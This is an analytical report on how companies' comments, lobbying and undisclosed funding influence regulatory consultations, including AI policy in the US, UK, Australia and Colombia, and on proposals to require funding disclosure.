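This probably understates the role of comments, because more than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attachment. In the 36 rulemakings, Fan and Yao could analyse about a third of the comments, and they recovered text from only 1,634 attachments. Organisations often send their comments as PDF files, so the missing ones probably include many of the long, technical submissions that officials say they value. Some obligations with no matching comment in the study may therefore have had one among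 the missing submissions.

The EPA revised obligations at similar rates whether commenters opposed or supported them. Fan and Yao take this as evidence against the idea that agencies simply add up preferences. But they recorded only whether an obligation changed, not whether it changed the way commenters wanted. If the EPA made a weekly reporting duty monthly, a company that had opposed the duty would gain something and a charity that had supported it would lose, but Fan and Yao would count a revision in both cases. Some obligations also drew both opposition and support, so the two groups of obligations overlap.

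### Did organisations do better than individuals?

Fan and Yao also examined 115 heavily discussed obligations that the EPA had either reworded or changed in substance. They counted a change as substantive if a regulated company would have to behave differently under the final version. The EPA changed the substance of 57 of the 70 obligations (81%) where organisations made up most of the commenters, and 43 of the 45 (96%) where they did not.

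Within the same rulemaking, the difference between individuals and organisations was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the results don't show that the EPA listens more to individuals. The researchers think that organisations and individuals take part in different kinds of rulemaking, and that their resources affect which obligations they can find and contest.

The study's labels for organisations and individuals are also rough. The bulk data did not include organisations' names, so Fan and Yao inferred the type of commenter from each comment's title. They counted anyone who wrote "on behalf of" someone as an individual, so a lawyer writing for an oil company could count as one. Under a stricter method, organisations made up most of the commenters on only 4 of 111 obligations, too few to compare. The study is more useful for its method than for its evidence on whose comments prevail.

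Fan and Yao's software first classed 58 of the obligations as mere rewording because the old and new texts were so similar, but only 15 remained in that group after the researchers read them. Changing a single word, from "must" to "may", removes a duty, so a text-analysis study that relies on similar wording to find unchanged rules will miss some of the changes that lobbyists work hardest for.

### A match is not the same as influence

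A final rule can match what a company asked for even if the company had no effect on it. Alignment means how close the rule is to what a commenter wanted. Influence means how different the rule is from the one the agency would have issued without that commenter:

influence = actual final rule − final rule without the commenter

Suppose an agency proposes to limit a pollutant to 10 units, and a company asks for a looser limit of 20.

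| What happened | Proposal | Final rule | Final rule without the company | Visible change | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comment persuaded the agency | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The agency was going to loosen the limit anyway | 10 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| The comment stopped the agency from tightening the limit | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The company won a looser limit before the proposal came out | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

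Researchers can read the proposal and the final rule, but they have to infer what the agency would have done without the company. A study that counts visible changes would wrongly attribute the change to the company in the second case and miss the company's influence in the third and fourth.

Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) sets a higher standard for claiming that an industry has captured a regulator. The researcher has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to bring this about. By this standard, Yackee and Yackee's finding is evidence of business influence but not of capture, because they did not judge whether the changes harmed the public, and some of the companies may have pointed out real mistakes.

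The studies also disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Yackee and Yackee checked whether a whole rule became stricter or lighter, Love checked whether the binding text changed after a citation, and Fan and Yao checked whether each obligation survived. A single valuable exemption won by a company in a 200-page rule might not show up in the first study, could count as a success in the second, and would be one revision among thousands in the third. Businesses could have an advantage on a few provisions that matter to them while having little effect on most of the text.

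All three start from the published proposal, but commenters may have had much of their influence before then. Walters (2019), in *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda*, gives the example of coal ash, the waste from coal-fired power stations. After the change of president in 2017, a consortium of electric utilities and industry associations petitioned the EPA to revisit parts of the Obama administration's rule. Four months later the agency agreed to reconsider it. A study of comments on the resulting proposal would start after the utilities had already won their first request.

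*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined the records of EPA standards for toxic air pollution. It found that before the agency published its proposals, industry communicated with it far more than public interest groups did. These contacts don't prove influence, since officials may have called the companies for technical details. But they suggest that a charity that first writes during the comment period is often responding to a proposal that industry has already discussed with the agency.

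Much of the written record on AI comes from requests for information, which belong to this early stage. Comments could matter more then, because nothing is settled yet, but research comparing proposed and final rules can't measure their effect at this stage.

### Do officials discount a comment for who paid for it?

An official who knows that a company funded a charity could give the charity's endorsement less weight, but the research on influence offers little evidence on whether officials do. Topazian and colleagues' results, as Tran and colleagues report them, concern what a comment contains. Love found that agencies often reject the well-resourced groups they cite, which could reflect such discounting or just disagreement with the groups' arguments.

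Bertrand and colleagues come closest to testing whether officials discount comments from a company's grantees. They found that the agency's explanation was closer to the company's when a grantee had commented, which suggests that officials did not fully discount those comments, although other lobbying could also explain the result. The officials may not have known about the grants, in which case their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done if they had known.

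Officials have reason to be sceptical of tobacco industry comments, because an international treaty tells governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government’s consultation* calls consultation responses a loophole in that protection. It warns that busy policymakers on tight deadlines may miss some of the industry's tactics, and recommends making references mandatory so that officials can check facts and flag industry-funded research. The warning is the researchers' judgment from reading the submissions, as they did not test what officials noticed.

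American law may also discourage officials from openly discounting a comment because of its funding. Agencies must address significant points whoever raises them, so pointing out that a chip maker funded a study would be a weak answer if the study found a real flaw in the rule. An official could more safely use the funding as a reason to check the study's methods.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could give officials the same comment on an AI rule, tell a random half that an AI developer funds the group that wrote it, and ask all of them how much weight they would give it. One version of the comment could contain data and another only an opinion. If officials reason as they should, learning about the funding would make them discount the opinion more than the data, because they can check the data.

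## Have AI policies followed what industry asked for?

AI policies have sometimes matched what technology companies asked for, but outsiders can rarely show that the companies' submissions influenced them. The US AI Action Plan gave companies much of what they wanted, but the administration had announced its aims before it asked for comments. British ministers dropped a copyright change that most AI developers supported, after nearly all respondents preferred other options. Outsiders can trace at most a few effects of the consultations on open model weights in the United States and on AI policy in Australia and Colombia, because officials published too little about how they used the submissions.

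### The US AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the order revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI and gave officials 180 days to write a plan. The White House asked for comments in February and published the plan on 23 July. Trump had therefore already revoked the Biden order when companies that wanted lighter regulation sent their comments.

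*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the subjects of the comments with those of the finished plan. It used topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to appear together and treats each group as a topic. Individuals expressed strong concerns about AI's effect on life, while companies, universities and other groups were more concerned with how the technology develops. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and reflected individuals' concerns less.

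The companies' letters and the plan can cover the same topic without agreeing about it. The overlap could also come from the White House's request for comments, since both the companies and the plan took up its theme of American dominance. A fairer test would compare the letters with the plan and with two earlier documents, the January order and the request for comments. If the plan is no closer to the letters than those documents were, the letters probably changed little.

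The IAPP compared the plan with the topics and requests in about 755 comments from companies, nonprofits, professional associations, academics and public bodies outside the federal government. The table combines the IAPP's findings with some of the requests that companies made.

| Request | Who made it | What happened in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More electricity and data centres | Anthropic, OpenAI and many others | In the plan, along with faster permits |
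| AI education and training | Universities, Amazon, Google and many others | In the plan |
| A federal law overriding state AI laws | Google and many other companies | No law, but agencies may consider a state's AI rules when they award funds |
| Freedom to train on copyright works | OpenAI and others | Not in the plan, but the president supported the idea in a speech |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Not in the plan |
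| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Many organisations | Not in the plan |

The first two requests are weak evidence of industry's influence because many kinds of organisation made them. Carnegie Mellon University wanted schools to teach AI across all subjects, and Amazon and Google wanted retraining for workers. A plan that funds education and training satisfies all three.

State laws are a better test of whether the plan followed industry's requests, because companies wanted to override them and many advocacy groups did not. The IAPP counts the plan's measures against state laws as new ideas, meaning that they departed from the main themes of the comments. But Carvão and colleagues found that many companies had asked for federal preemption of state laws. The IAPP looked for themes across all the organisations, so a request that was common among companies could look unusual in the whole set.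 Comparing the plan with companies' comments separately, as Karakanta and colleagues did, is a better way to check whether industry got what it asked for.

On copyright, the result depends on what counts as policy. The plan does not mention copyright, which disappointed both OpenAI and the thousands of individuals who had written about artists. But in his speech announcing the plan, Trump argued that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it inhibits innovation. A researcher who analysed only the plan's text would miss this and conclude that OpenAI got nothing on copyright.

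Some of the gaps may exist simply because the plan is advice to federal agencies and has no legal force. Only Congress could pass a national privacy law, for example. Alongside the plan, Trump signed three executive orders that do bind agencies. One speeds up permits for data centres, as companies had wanted. Another bars the government from using what the administration calls "woke AI", a subject that only a few of the organisations had treated as a priority.

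A plan can also adopt a request in a form its supporters did not have in mind. Many organisations praised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and some wanted to expand it. Under the plan, NIST keeps the framework but must remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. A simple count of matches would record this as a success for everyone who had praised the framework.

The comparisons are good evidence that the plan suited technology companies better than it suited most individuals who wrote in. Because the White House published no draft beforehand showing what officials intended, the comparisons are only weak evidence that the companies' submissions caused this.

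### Open model weights

NTIA consulted the public on open model weights after an October 2023 order from President Biden. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) found that the agency's final report, published in July 2024, gave no real account of what the public had said. She is slightly inconsistent on this, writing in one place that the report contained no details about the public's response and in another that it "barely referred" to the comments. Either way, readers could not learn from NTIA how the comments had affected its advice.

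The only evidence Aaronson found that officials had considered the comments was a speech that Alan Davidson, then the head of NTIA, gave at a Washington think tank on 21 March 2024. Davidson described two lessons, that the agency should compare the risks of open models with those that already exist from closed models and public information, and that openness is a matter of degree. But the comment period did not close until 27 March, and the start-up group Engine and the software company Databricks both dated their comments 27 March. If a late comment made the same points as Davidson, the commenter could have taken them from the speech.

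Aaronson tried to ask NTIA directly, first writing to its contact person in August. Davidson later arranged a discussion with staff for 4 October. Two days before the meeting, she asked to interview the staff about the consultation, and NTIA cancelled. The agency broke no rule by publishing so little, because the consultation was a request for information.

NTIA concluded that open weights bring many benefits, including more competition and less dominance by a few large developers. Most commenters also supported open systems, often while acknowledging risks. Companies took different sides, so the conclusion was not a victory for industry as a whole. Databricks argued that open models would increase innovation and competition. OpenAI said it supported open-source AI but that keeping its own models closed had let it study and reduce risks after their release. Many of the anonymous individuals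 also strongly favoured open systems. Because so many commenters agreed with NTIA's conclusion, we can't tell from it which of them influenced the agency, if any did.

The commenters were also unlike the general public. Aaronson found that most people who signed their comments had a direct stake in the subject, for instance as engineers, artists or teachers. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 23% supported making powerful AI models open source, 47% opposed it and 30% did not know. NTIA could therefore have followed its commenters and still reached a conclusion that most people with an opinion opposed.

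### Colombia and Australia

Colombia's science ministry published a draft of its AI roadmap before consulting the public, so researchers can compare the draft with the final version. The ministry released the final version on 12 February 2024, six days after the consultation closed. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes that came from the public.

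The ministry gives a different account. In the final roadmap, it says citizens' opinions and technical suggestions "improved" the document. In May 2025 it told the researchers by email that its technical staff had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. This is possible, since staff could have read 73 replies in six days. But the ministry did not list the changes, so checking its claim would require comparing the two versions line by line.

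Even then, the comparison might miss most of industry's influence. Only 18 of the 73 replies came from the private sector, and the ministry had consulted industry leaders and academics before the public consultation.

In January 2024, five months after its consultation on safe and responsible AI closed, the Australian government released an interim response that set out what people had said and what it planned to do. Officials answered suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual, among others. Submitters had called for specialised oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards for AI. It also promised to explore a permanent advisory body.

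Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless gave Australia the same rating as Colombia and the United States. Their scale of public participation runs from informing people to letting them decide, and they judged that all three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public without being responsive. This seems a little harsh on Australia, because they also reported that officials explained how submissions had led to the expert group. Still, the group was a small concession, because it operated only until 30 September 2024 and a government can appoint advisers without accepting any particular rule.

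Readers can trace a few suggestions from a named organisation to an official answer in the Australian response, which is impossible with the NTIA report. But the Australian response still can't show what ministers would have done without the submissions. While the consultation was open, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have encouraged more people to respond. It could also have made ministers more cautious about automated systems, whatever the submissions contained.

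### Copyright in Britain

The British consultation on copyright and AI is the best evidence here of a government moving away from what AI developers wanted. Only 3% of those who replied through the online survey chose the government's preferred option, a copyright exception with an opt-out for right holders. According to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), 88% wanted to require licences in all cases, 7% wanted no change, 0.5% wanted a broad exception without an opt-out, and 1.5% stated no preference.

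These percentages measure who chose to reply, mainly right holders and people who shared their views. Over 3,000 responses used templates, but these don't explain the result. Suppose 3,800 responses, about a third of the total, were based on templates, all of them arrived through the survey, and every one backed licences. Without them, support for licences would fall from 88% to 81%, because

(0.88 × 10,112 − 3,800) / (10,112 − 3,800) ≈ 0.81

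Support for the government's option would rise only from 3% to just under 5%. A public campaign could also have persuaded people to write their own responses, and this calculation can't remove those responses.

The government promised that a person would read every response, without using AI. About 80 officials read roughly 144 responses each, recording the option each respondent chose and the themes they raised. Most creative businesses strongly opposed the government's proposal, while most respondents from the technology sector, including AI developers, favoured one of the two exceptions.

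In March 2026 the UK government announced that it no longer preferred the exception with an opt-out, but it did not adopt any of the alternatives. The law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) that copying protected works for commercial AI training in Britain will still require a licence. Creators kept their existing protection but did not get the stronger rules that most respondents wanted.

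| Question | Creative industries | Technology companies | Government in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the law allow training unless owners opt out? | Strongly opposed | Mostly in favour of this or a broader exception | No longer its preference |
| Should the law require licences in all cases? | Mostly in favour | Mostly preferred an exception | Not adopted |
| Should developers have to disclose their training data? | Wanted mandatory standards | Wanted high-level commitments led by industry | Work with industry on best practice, with legislation possible later |

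The government's position on disclosure was closer to the technology companies'. Most respondents wanted developers to reveal the sources of their training data, but ministers chose to develop voluntary practice first. Phelan's petition on Parliament's website, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty to disclose and gathered more than 10,000 signatures. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice as part of a review it had announced in March.

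Copyright law abroad also limits what creators gained. The government acknowledges that developers often train models in countries with more flexible copyright laws. A developer that does so may not need a British licence at all, so the lack of reform harms it less than the public debate might suggest.

Ministers said they changed their minds partly because of the "strong views" expressed in the consultation, and also because of gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in the AI sector. Their economic work had left it uncertain how much AI investment a new exception would attract. Some AI and research organisations had also complained that the proposed exception was more restrictive than the rules in other countries, so the policy had lost support on both sides.

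Parliament was putting pressure on ministers at the same time. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) describes how a backlash from the creative industries led the two Houses to send a data bill back and forth. They compromised by requiring ministers to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said on that day that the government "no longer has a preferred option". The same organisations could write to the consultation, lobby members of the Lords and talk to newspapers, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the submissions.

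The case is evidence that AI companies do not always get what they ask for. Ministers dropped the exception even though the government had already agreed with most of the companies and the Tony Blair Institute had publicly supported the exception. But the opponents included publishers, record companies and film studios with money at stake, so their limited success does not show that charities or members of the public could have done the same without them.

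The outcome is also undecided. According to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*, the government's plans included a consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or face) and a taskforce on labelling AI content. The consultation was due in summer 2026, but on 13 October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the culture committee, was still asking when it would begin. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also complained that it was unclear which minister was responsible for the subject.

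### Governments that already agreed

A government can agree with industry before the first submission arrives, as the Trump administration did when it issued its January 2025 order on AI. When its AI Action Plan later included some of what companies had asked for, the companies may have persuaded officials, supplied useful detail for something officials already wanted, or had no effect.

The British government also began by siding with developers, but it announced a specific option and later abandoned it. The British case is more informative than the Action Plan because it shows both the government's starting position and its later change. It at least rules out the possibility that ministers used the consultation only to confirm a decision they had already made.

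Prior agreement between officials and companies can result from influence. Companies may have persuaded politicians years earlier, or donated to their campaigns. Officials who once worked in the industry may share its outlook without being lobbied. An administration elected on a promise to cut regulation will agree with many companies for reasons that have little to do with AI. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know what officials thought before they heard from industry, and few governments record that.

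When companies disagree, as they do on chip exports, almost any decision will match some company's request. A more useful test would be whether the government sides more often with companies that spend more on lobbying, or with those that have closer links to officials.

### Influence outside the written record

Written submissions are only part of what officials hear from companies. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which companies were influencing American AI policy, how they did it, and what outcomes would amount to regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

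| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials take up | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or control over what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status, or deference to prestigious people and companies | 7 |
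| Media capture, or influence over news coverage | 7 |

Agenda-setting came up most often, and it is especially hard to detect in a consultation because the agency decides which problems to ask about before it writes its questions. A company that convinced officials to ask about competition with China, for example, could submit nothing and still benefit from the answers.

The numbers are counts of how many experts mentioned each channel, and don't measure how often companies use it or how well it works. Seventeen interviews are enough to list plausible channels, but a different group of experts could easily have produced a different order. Agenda-setting may have topped the list partly because the term covers many activities.

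In a study of news coverage, Birhane and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and grouped them into five categories. They read 100 articles and marked each passage that fitted a pattern, which gave 249 instances. According to the University of Edinburgh, the articles appeared between 2023 and 2025 around four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

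The most common categories were influence over public debate and "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed interpretations of copyright, privacy, competition and labour law. The researchers also recorded the arguments that accompanied these practices, most often that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest requires lighter rules. They also found former policymakers who went on to advise or work for large AI companies. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory in Dublin, describes the industry's influence as large and growing.

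Some of these cases have little to do with consultations. An AI company that trains on pirated books may break copyright law, but that doesn't mean it has influenced a regulator. "Narrative capture" covers *attempts* to influence officials, so it can include attempts that failed. It also risks treating ordinary argument as capture. A company that honestly believes a rule will slow innovation has to be able to say so in a submission, and it may be right.

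The 249 cases also cover only what reporters noticed around four events, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that corporate influence caused citizens to lose power.

Lobbying records are more systematic. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, searched the reports that lobbyists file with the US House of Representatives for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles and data centres. Its report, *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), counted 3,570 people who reported lobbying on at least one of these subjects in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022.

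| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who reported work on AI, vehicles or data centres | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Clients who paid for it | 304 | 1,024 |
| Lobbyist–client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 |
| Lobbyists who reported work on data centres | 68 | 406 |

The third measure counts a lobbyist once for each client. In 2025, companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs. Unions, universities, advocacy organisations and other non-corporate clients made up the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

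Companies and trade associations sent 46% of organisations' comments to NTIA in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the years and subjects differ, but it suggests that industry is more dominant in lobbying than in written comments. This would make sense, because a charity can write a comment at little cost, but few charities can keep lobbyists in Washington all year.

In these totals, someone who spent one afternoon on AI and the rest of the year on taxes counts the same as a full-time AI lobbyist. The search also missed people who wrote "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centres. The lobbyists don't all want the same thing, either. Software and related services companies accounted for less than a third of the activity, and the clients also included Netflix and News Corp, whose films and journalism AI developers might want to use for training.

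Tanglis and O'Grady's data can't support their claim that the surge in lobbying "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Congress had passed little AI regulation before the surge either, and the reports don't show what the lobbyists asked for or whether anyone agreed. Companies may also hire more lobbyists because they expect new laws.

Some lobbying efforts appear in neither the lobbying reports nor a comment file. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of PJM Interconnection, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Data centres need its power, and it makes many decisions through meetings with interested parties. The consulting firm of Rich Glick, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator, represents the Data Center Coalition at PJM, and this work does not appear in federal AI dockets.

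Even the written record is incomplete. Tran and colleagues had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that agencies had officially invited but not published. Private letters and briefing papers are usually harder to find, because outsiders may not know they exist.

### What OpenAI told European officials

A briefing paper of this kind became public in 2023. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported on documents that Time magazine had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been calling publicly for AI regulation, but in 2022 the company had argued to European officials that the planned AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. That label would have brought strict requirements, including human oversight.

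OpenAI wrote in a September 2022 paper that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but added that people could use the model in high-risk ways. The version of the EU AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include earlier wording that suggested such systems were inherently high-risk. It set a shorter list of duties for developers of what it called foundation models.

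OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, and that it had given them an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft on that basis. It added that the Act had changed substantially since, and that it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

The two positions conflict less than the headline suggests, because someone can want AI regulation and still think a particular category is too broad. OpenAI also wrote the private paper before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Altman made his best-known calls for regulation afterward, so the company may have changed its mind as its models improved. Still, someone who heard only Altman's public statements in 2023 would not have guessed that OpenAI had asked for lighter treatment of its own products.

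It is less clear whether the paper changed the law. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on developers of general-purpose systems, and members of the Parliament had their own reasons to rewrite the text after ChatGPT became popular. The documents show that the later draft was closer to what OpenAI had asked for, but attributing the change to OpenAI would require evidence from the people who wrote that draft.

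## Would disclosing funding improve consultations?

Disclosure would give officials information they seldom have now, and surveys suggest that readers trust a source less once they know about a conflict of interest. Disclosure is less certain to make readers' beliefs more accurate. In the best-known experiments, advisers who had to disclose a conflict gave more biased advice, and the people they advised did not fully correct for the bias. A disclosure rule would also miss much of the money unless it covered general grants and membership dues, and the American officials who write court rules have recently backed away from covering either.

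### What consultations ask now

Most consultations collect information about who is responding but not about who funds them. On Regulations.gov, people can comment as individuals, for an organisation or anonymously, and the form has no general question about funding. Aaronson notes that the US government neither encourages nor discourages anonymous comments.

The European Commission's consultation website asks organisations for their Transparency Register number, if they have one. Officials can then look up the donors a nonprofit has declared, though the register omits many donors. British departments often ask representative groups whom they represent rather than who funds them. An exception was the UK government's 2023 consultation on a "smokefree generation", which asked everyone who replied to disclose any links to the tobacco industry, including funding. AI consultations do not appear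 to have a standard question about links to AI companies.

Asking about funding may not be enough, since staff of technology-funded think tanks did not disclose that funding at the Commission's 2024 workshops. But Canadian patient groups do declare their ties to drug companies. A direct question such as "Do you receive money from the maker of this drug?" is much harder to misread than a question about affiliation.

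### Medical journals and court briefs

Medical journals have asked authors about their financial ties for decades. Many use a shared form on which authors list who supported the work and their other relevant financial relationships over the past three years. The journal publishes these disclosures and leaves readers to judge their significance. Nearly all major economics journals now have disclosure policies too, but these policies rely largely on authors' honesty. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which only 2% of the economists who responded believed that academic economists disclose their conflicts appropriately.

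Friend-of-the-court (amicus) briefs, which people or groups outside a case submit to inform the judges, are closer to consultation submissions. Funding can mislead judges in the same way as regulators. Bertrand and colleagues describe a judge who cited briefs from the local NAACP and the Hispanic Federation when striking down New York City's limit on large sugary drinks. Both groups had received money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo.

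Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure already requires some disclosure in federal appeals courts. An outside group that files a brief must disclose whether a party or its lawyer helped to write or pay for it. The group must also name anyone else who gave money intended for the brief, except its own members and lawyer. A company that is not a party can therefore join a trade association, pay for the association's brief and remain unnamed.

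Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and Representative Henry Johnson, both Democrats, prompted the attempt to tighten the disclosure rule for amicus briefs, according to U.S. Courts' *Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse and Rep. Henry Johnson, Jr. (21-AP-C)*. One proposal would have required groups to disclose when a party or its lawyer had supplied at least 25% of their annual revenue. The advisory committee on appellate rules rejected that proposal in April 2025, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judicial Panel Drops Donor Disclosure Provision in Amicus Brief Disclosure Rule*. The wider package had drawn more than 400 comment letters, and lawyers for both plaintiffs and defendants opposed it, according to *Some FRAP 29 amendments move forward* (2025).

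The committee kept a narrower provision against evasion. A group would have had to name any member who had joined within the past year and given more than $100 for the brief. The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, approved this version in September 2025. It went to the Supreme Court on 16 October, according to *Request to Withdraw Proposed Amendments to Appellate Rules 29 and 32* (Dever and Eid, 2026).

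The Conference's own executive committee then objected that new members might stop contributing to briefs if they had to reveal their membership. The rulemakers withdrew the package in March 2026. In April, the advisory committee voted 5–1, with one abstention, to remove the provision on new members, citing the negative reaction and the "unclear extent of the problem" (Eid, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*).

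In June the committee above it unanimously approved the revised text and recommended it to the September session of the Judicial Conference (2026). Groups would have to describe their history and experience, and say whether a party to the case owns or controls most of the organisation. They would still have to name non-members who help pay for a brief, but only those who give more than $100. The Supreme Court must also approve the change and Congress must have time to review it, so it could not take effect before December 2027.

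### Proposals for rulemaking

In 2013 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried a broader approach when it proposed limits on silica, a dust from cutting stone and concrete that can cause fatal lung disease. In *Occupational Exposure to Crystalline Silica; Extension of Comment Period* (2013), OSHA asked people who submitted research to say who had funded it, whether a company or group that the rule might affect had reviewed the findings beforehand, and whether the researchers had financial ties to anyone with an interest in the rule. It also asked people who commented on its scientific analysis about their own financial ties, and whether an interested party had reviewed their comments.

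The public health researcher Monforton (2013) welcomed the request and wrote that OSHA had never before asked commenters on a proposed rule for such disclosures. Senators led by the Republican Lamar Alexander objected. According to Scientific American, they warned of a "chilling effect" and questioned whether OSHA would prejudge comments by who had sent them. OSHA said in its notice that it would consider everything it received. It also made disclosure voluntary, so a commenter with an embarrassing tie could leave the questions unanswered.

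The silica request covered more kinds of tie than Rule 29 does:

| Tie between a company and the group that writes | OSHA's request | Rule 29, current or revised |
|---|---|---|
| A company outside the group pays for the document | Yes | Yes, but only above $100 in the revised version |
| A member company pays for it | Yes | Only if the company is a party to the case |
| A company gives the group a general grant | Yes | No |
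| A company reviews the draft | Yes | No, unless a party or its lawyer wrote part of it |

The last three rows matter most for AI consultations. Member companies pay for nearly everything a trade association does, and think tanks can receive large sums for general support, as CDT did from the Packard Foundation. If agencies copied Rule 29, a chip maker could give a think tank $1 million a year for general support without being named in any of its comments.

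The rejected 25% threshold would reveal some of this money. Apple supplies half the budget of ACT, the app developers' association, and would be well over the threshold. CDT's corporate donors together supply 24% of its income, so none of them would reach it. A consultation also has no parties, so officials would need to define who has a stake, and almost any large business could claim an interest in AI rules. A workable disclosure requirement might cover only money from companies that the proposed rule would directly regulate.

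Bertrand and colleagues note that Senator Elizabeth Warren called in 2016 for commenters to disclose the "financial arrangements and editorial relationships" behind their comments. They recommend that every organisation giving input on regulations provide at least a conflict-of-interest statement. The Stop Corporate Capture Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced in 2021 and again in 2023, would have required disclosure of funding and conflicts behind research submitted in rulemaking, but Congress passed neither version. A law limited to rulemaking could miss many AI consultations, because agencies often use requests for information instead.

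### Why disclosure might help

Besides making a paid endorsement look independent, undisclosed ties can hurt groups that take no money from industry, because a suspicious official may discount everyone. Suppose again that an official gives a company's claim even odds. Half of the groups that might endorse it take the company's money and would endorse it in any case. The other half judge independently, and would endorse it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. If the official knows these odds but can't tell the groups apart, one endorsement should raise the official's belief only to:

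(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) / [(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1)] = 0.90 / 1.55 ≈ 58%

If groups disclosed their funding honestly, the figures would return to 73% after an endorsement from an independent group and 50% after one from a funded group. An independent charity therefore has a reason to want a disclosure rule even if it never reads anyone else's comments.

Barrios and colleagues found signs that readers of economics research suspect some papers of hidden conflicts of interest. Disclosing a conflict reduced trust in a paper by 28% on average, but the researchers estimate that readers value a conflicted paper 39% less than an identical paper with no conflict. The second figure is larger because readers had already allowed for some hidden conflicts before any disclosure.

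### Harassment, merit and evasion

The main legal objection in the United States is that donors may face retaliation and stop giving. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Standing Up for the First Amendment* makes this objection to the Rule 29 changes. It relies on *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership lists because members could have faced violence or lost their jobs. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. The government must show a "substantial relation" between such a demand and an important public interest, and must tailor the demand narrowly.

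The Roundtable says the Rule 29 proposal would have reached contributors who gave as little as $100. But the version sent to the Supreme Court covered only money intended for a brief, as another opponent acknowledges in NTUF's *US Courts Withdraw Disastrous Donor Privacy Rule Change for Amicus Filers*. An ordinary member who gave $150 to a group's general funds would have stayed anonymous.

The worry about harassment is most convincing for private individuals who support unpopular causes, and weaker for a company that pays a group to comment on a rule the company would have to follow. Agencies could exempt individuals and small gifts and still ask about a $225,000 donation from a regulated utility. But companies can face retaliation too. An AI developer that wants federal contracts might stop funding a civil liberties group if the administration could see that the developer had funded the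 group's criticism.

The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, called the Rule 29 changes a "constitutionally problematic solution to a nonexistent problem". But the work of Bertrand and colleagues is evidence that a problem exists in rulemaking, where corporate grants appear to increase the number of comments on rules the donors care about.

Some critics also argue that officials should judge a comment by its content, and medical research gives this argument some support. Barrios and colleagues combined reviews published between 1998 and 2023 and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that favoured the sponsor. The gap was far larger in observational studies, where the odds were 22.4 times as high, and much smaller in randomised trials. An official who discounted every industry-funded study equally would trust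 some too much and others too little.

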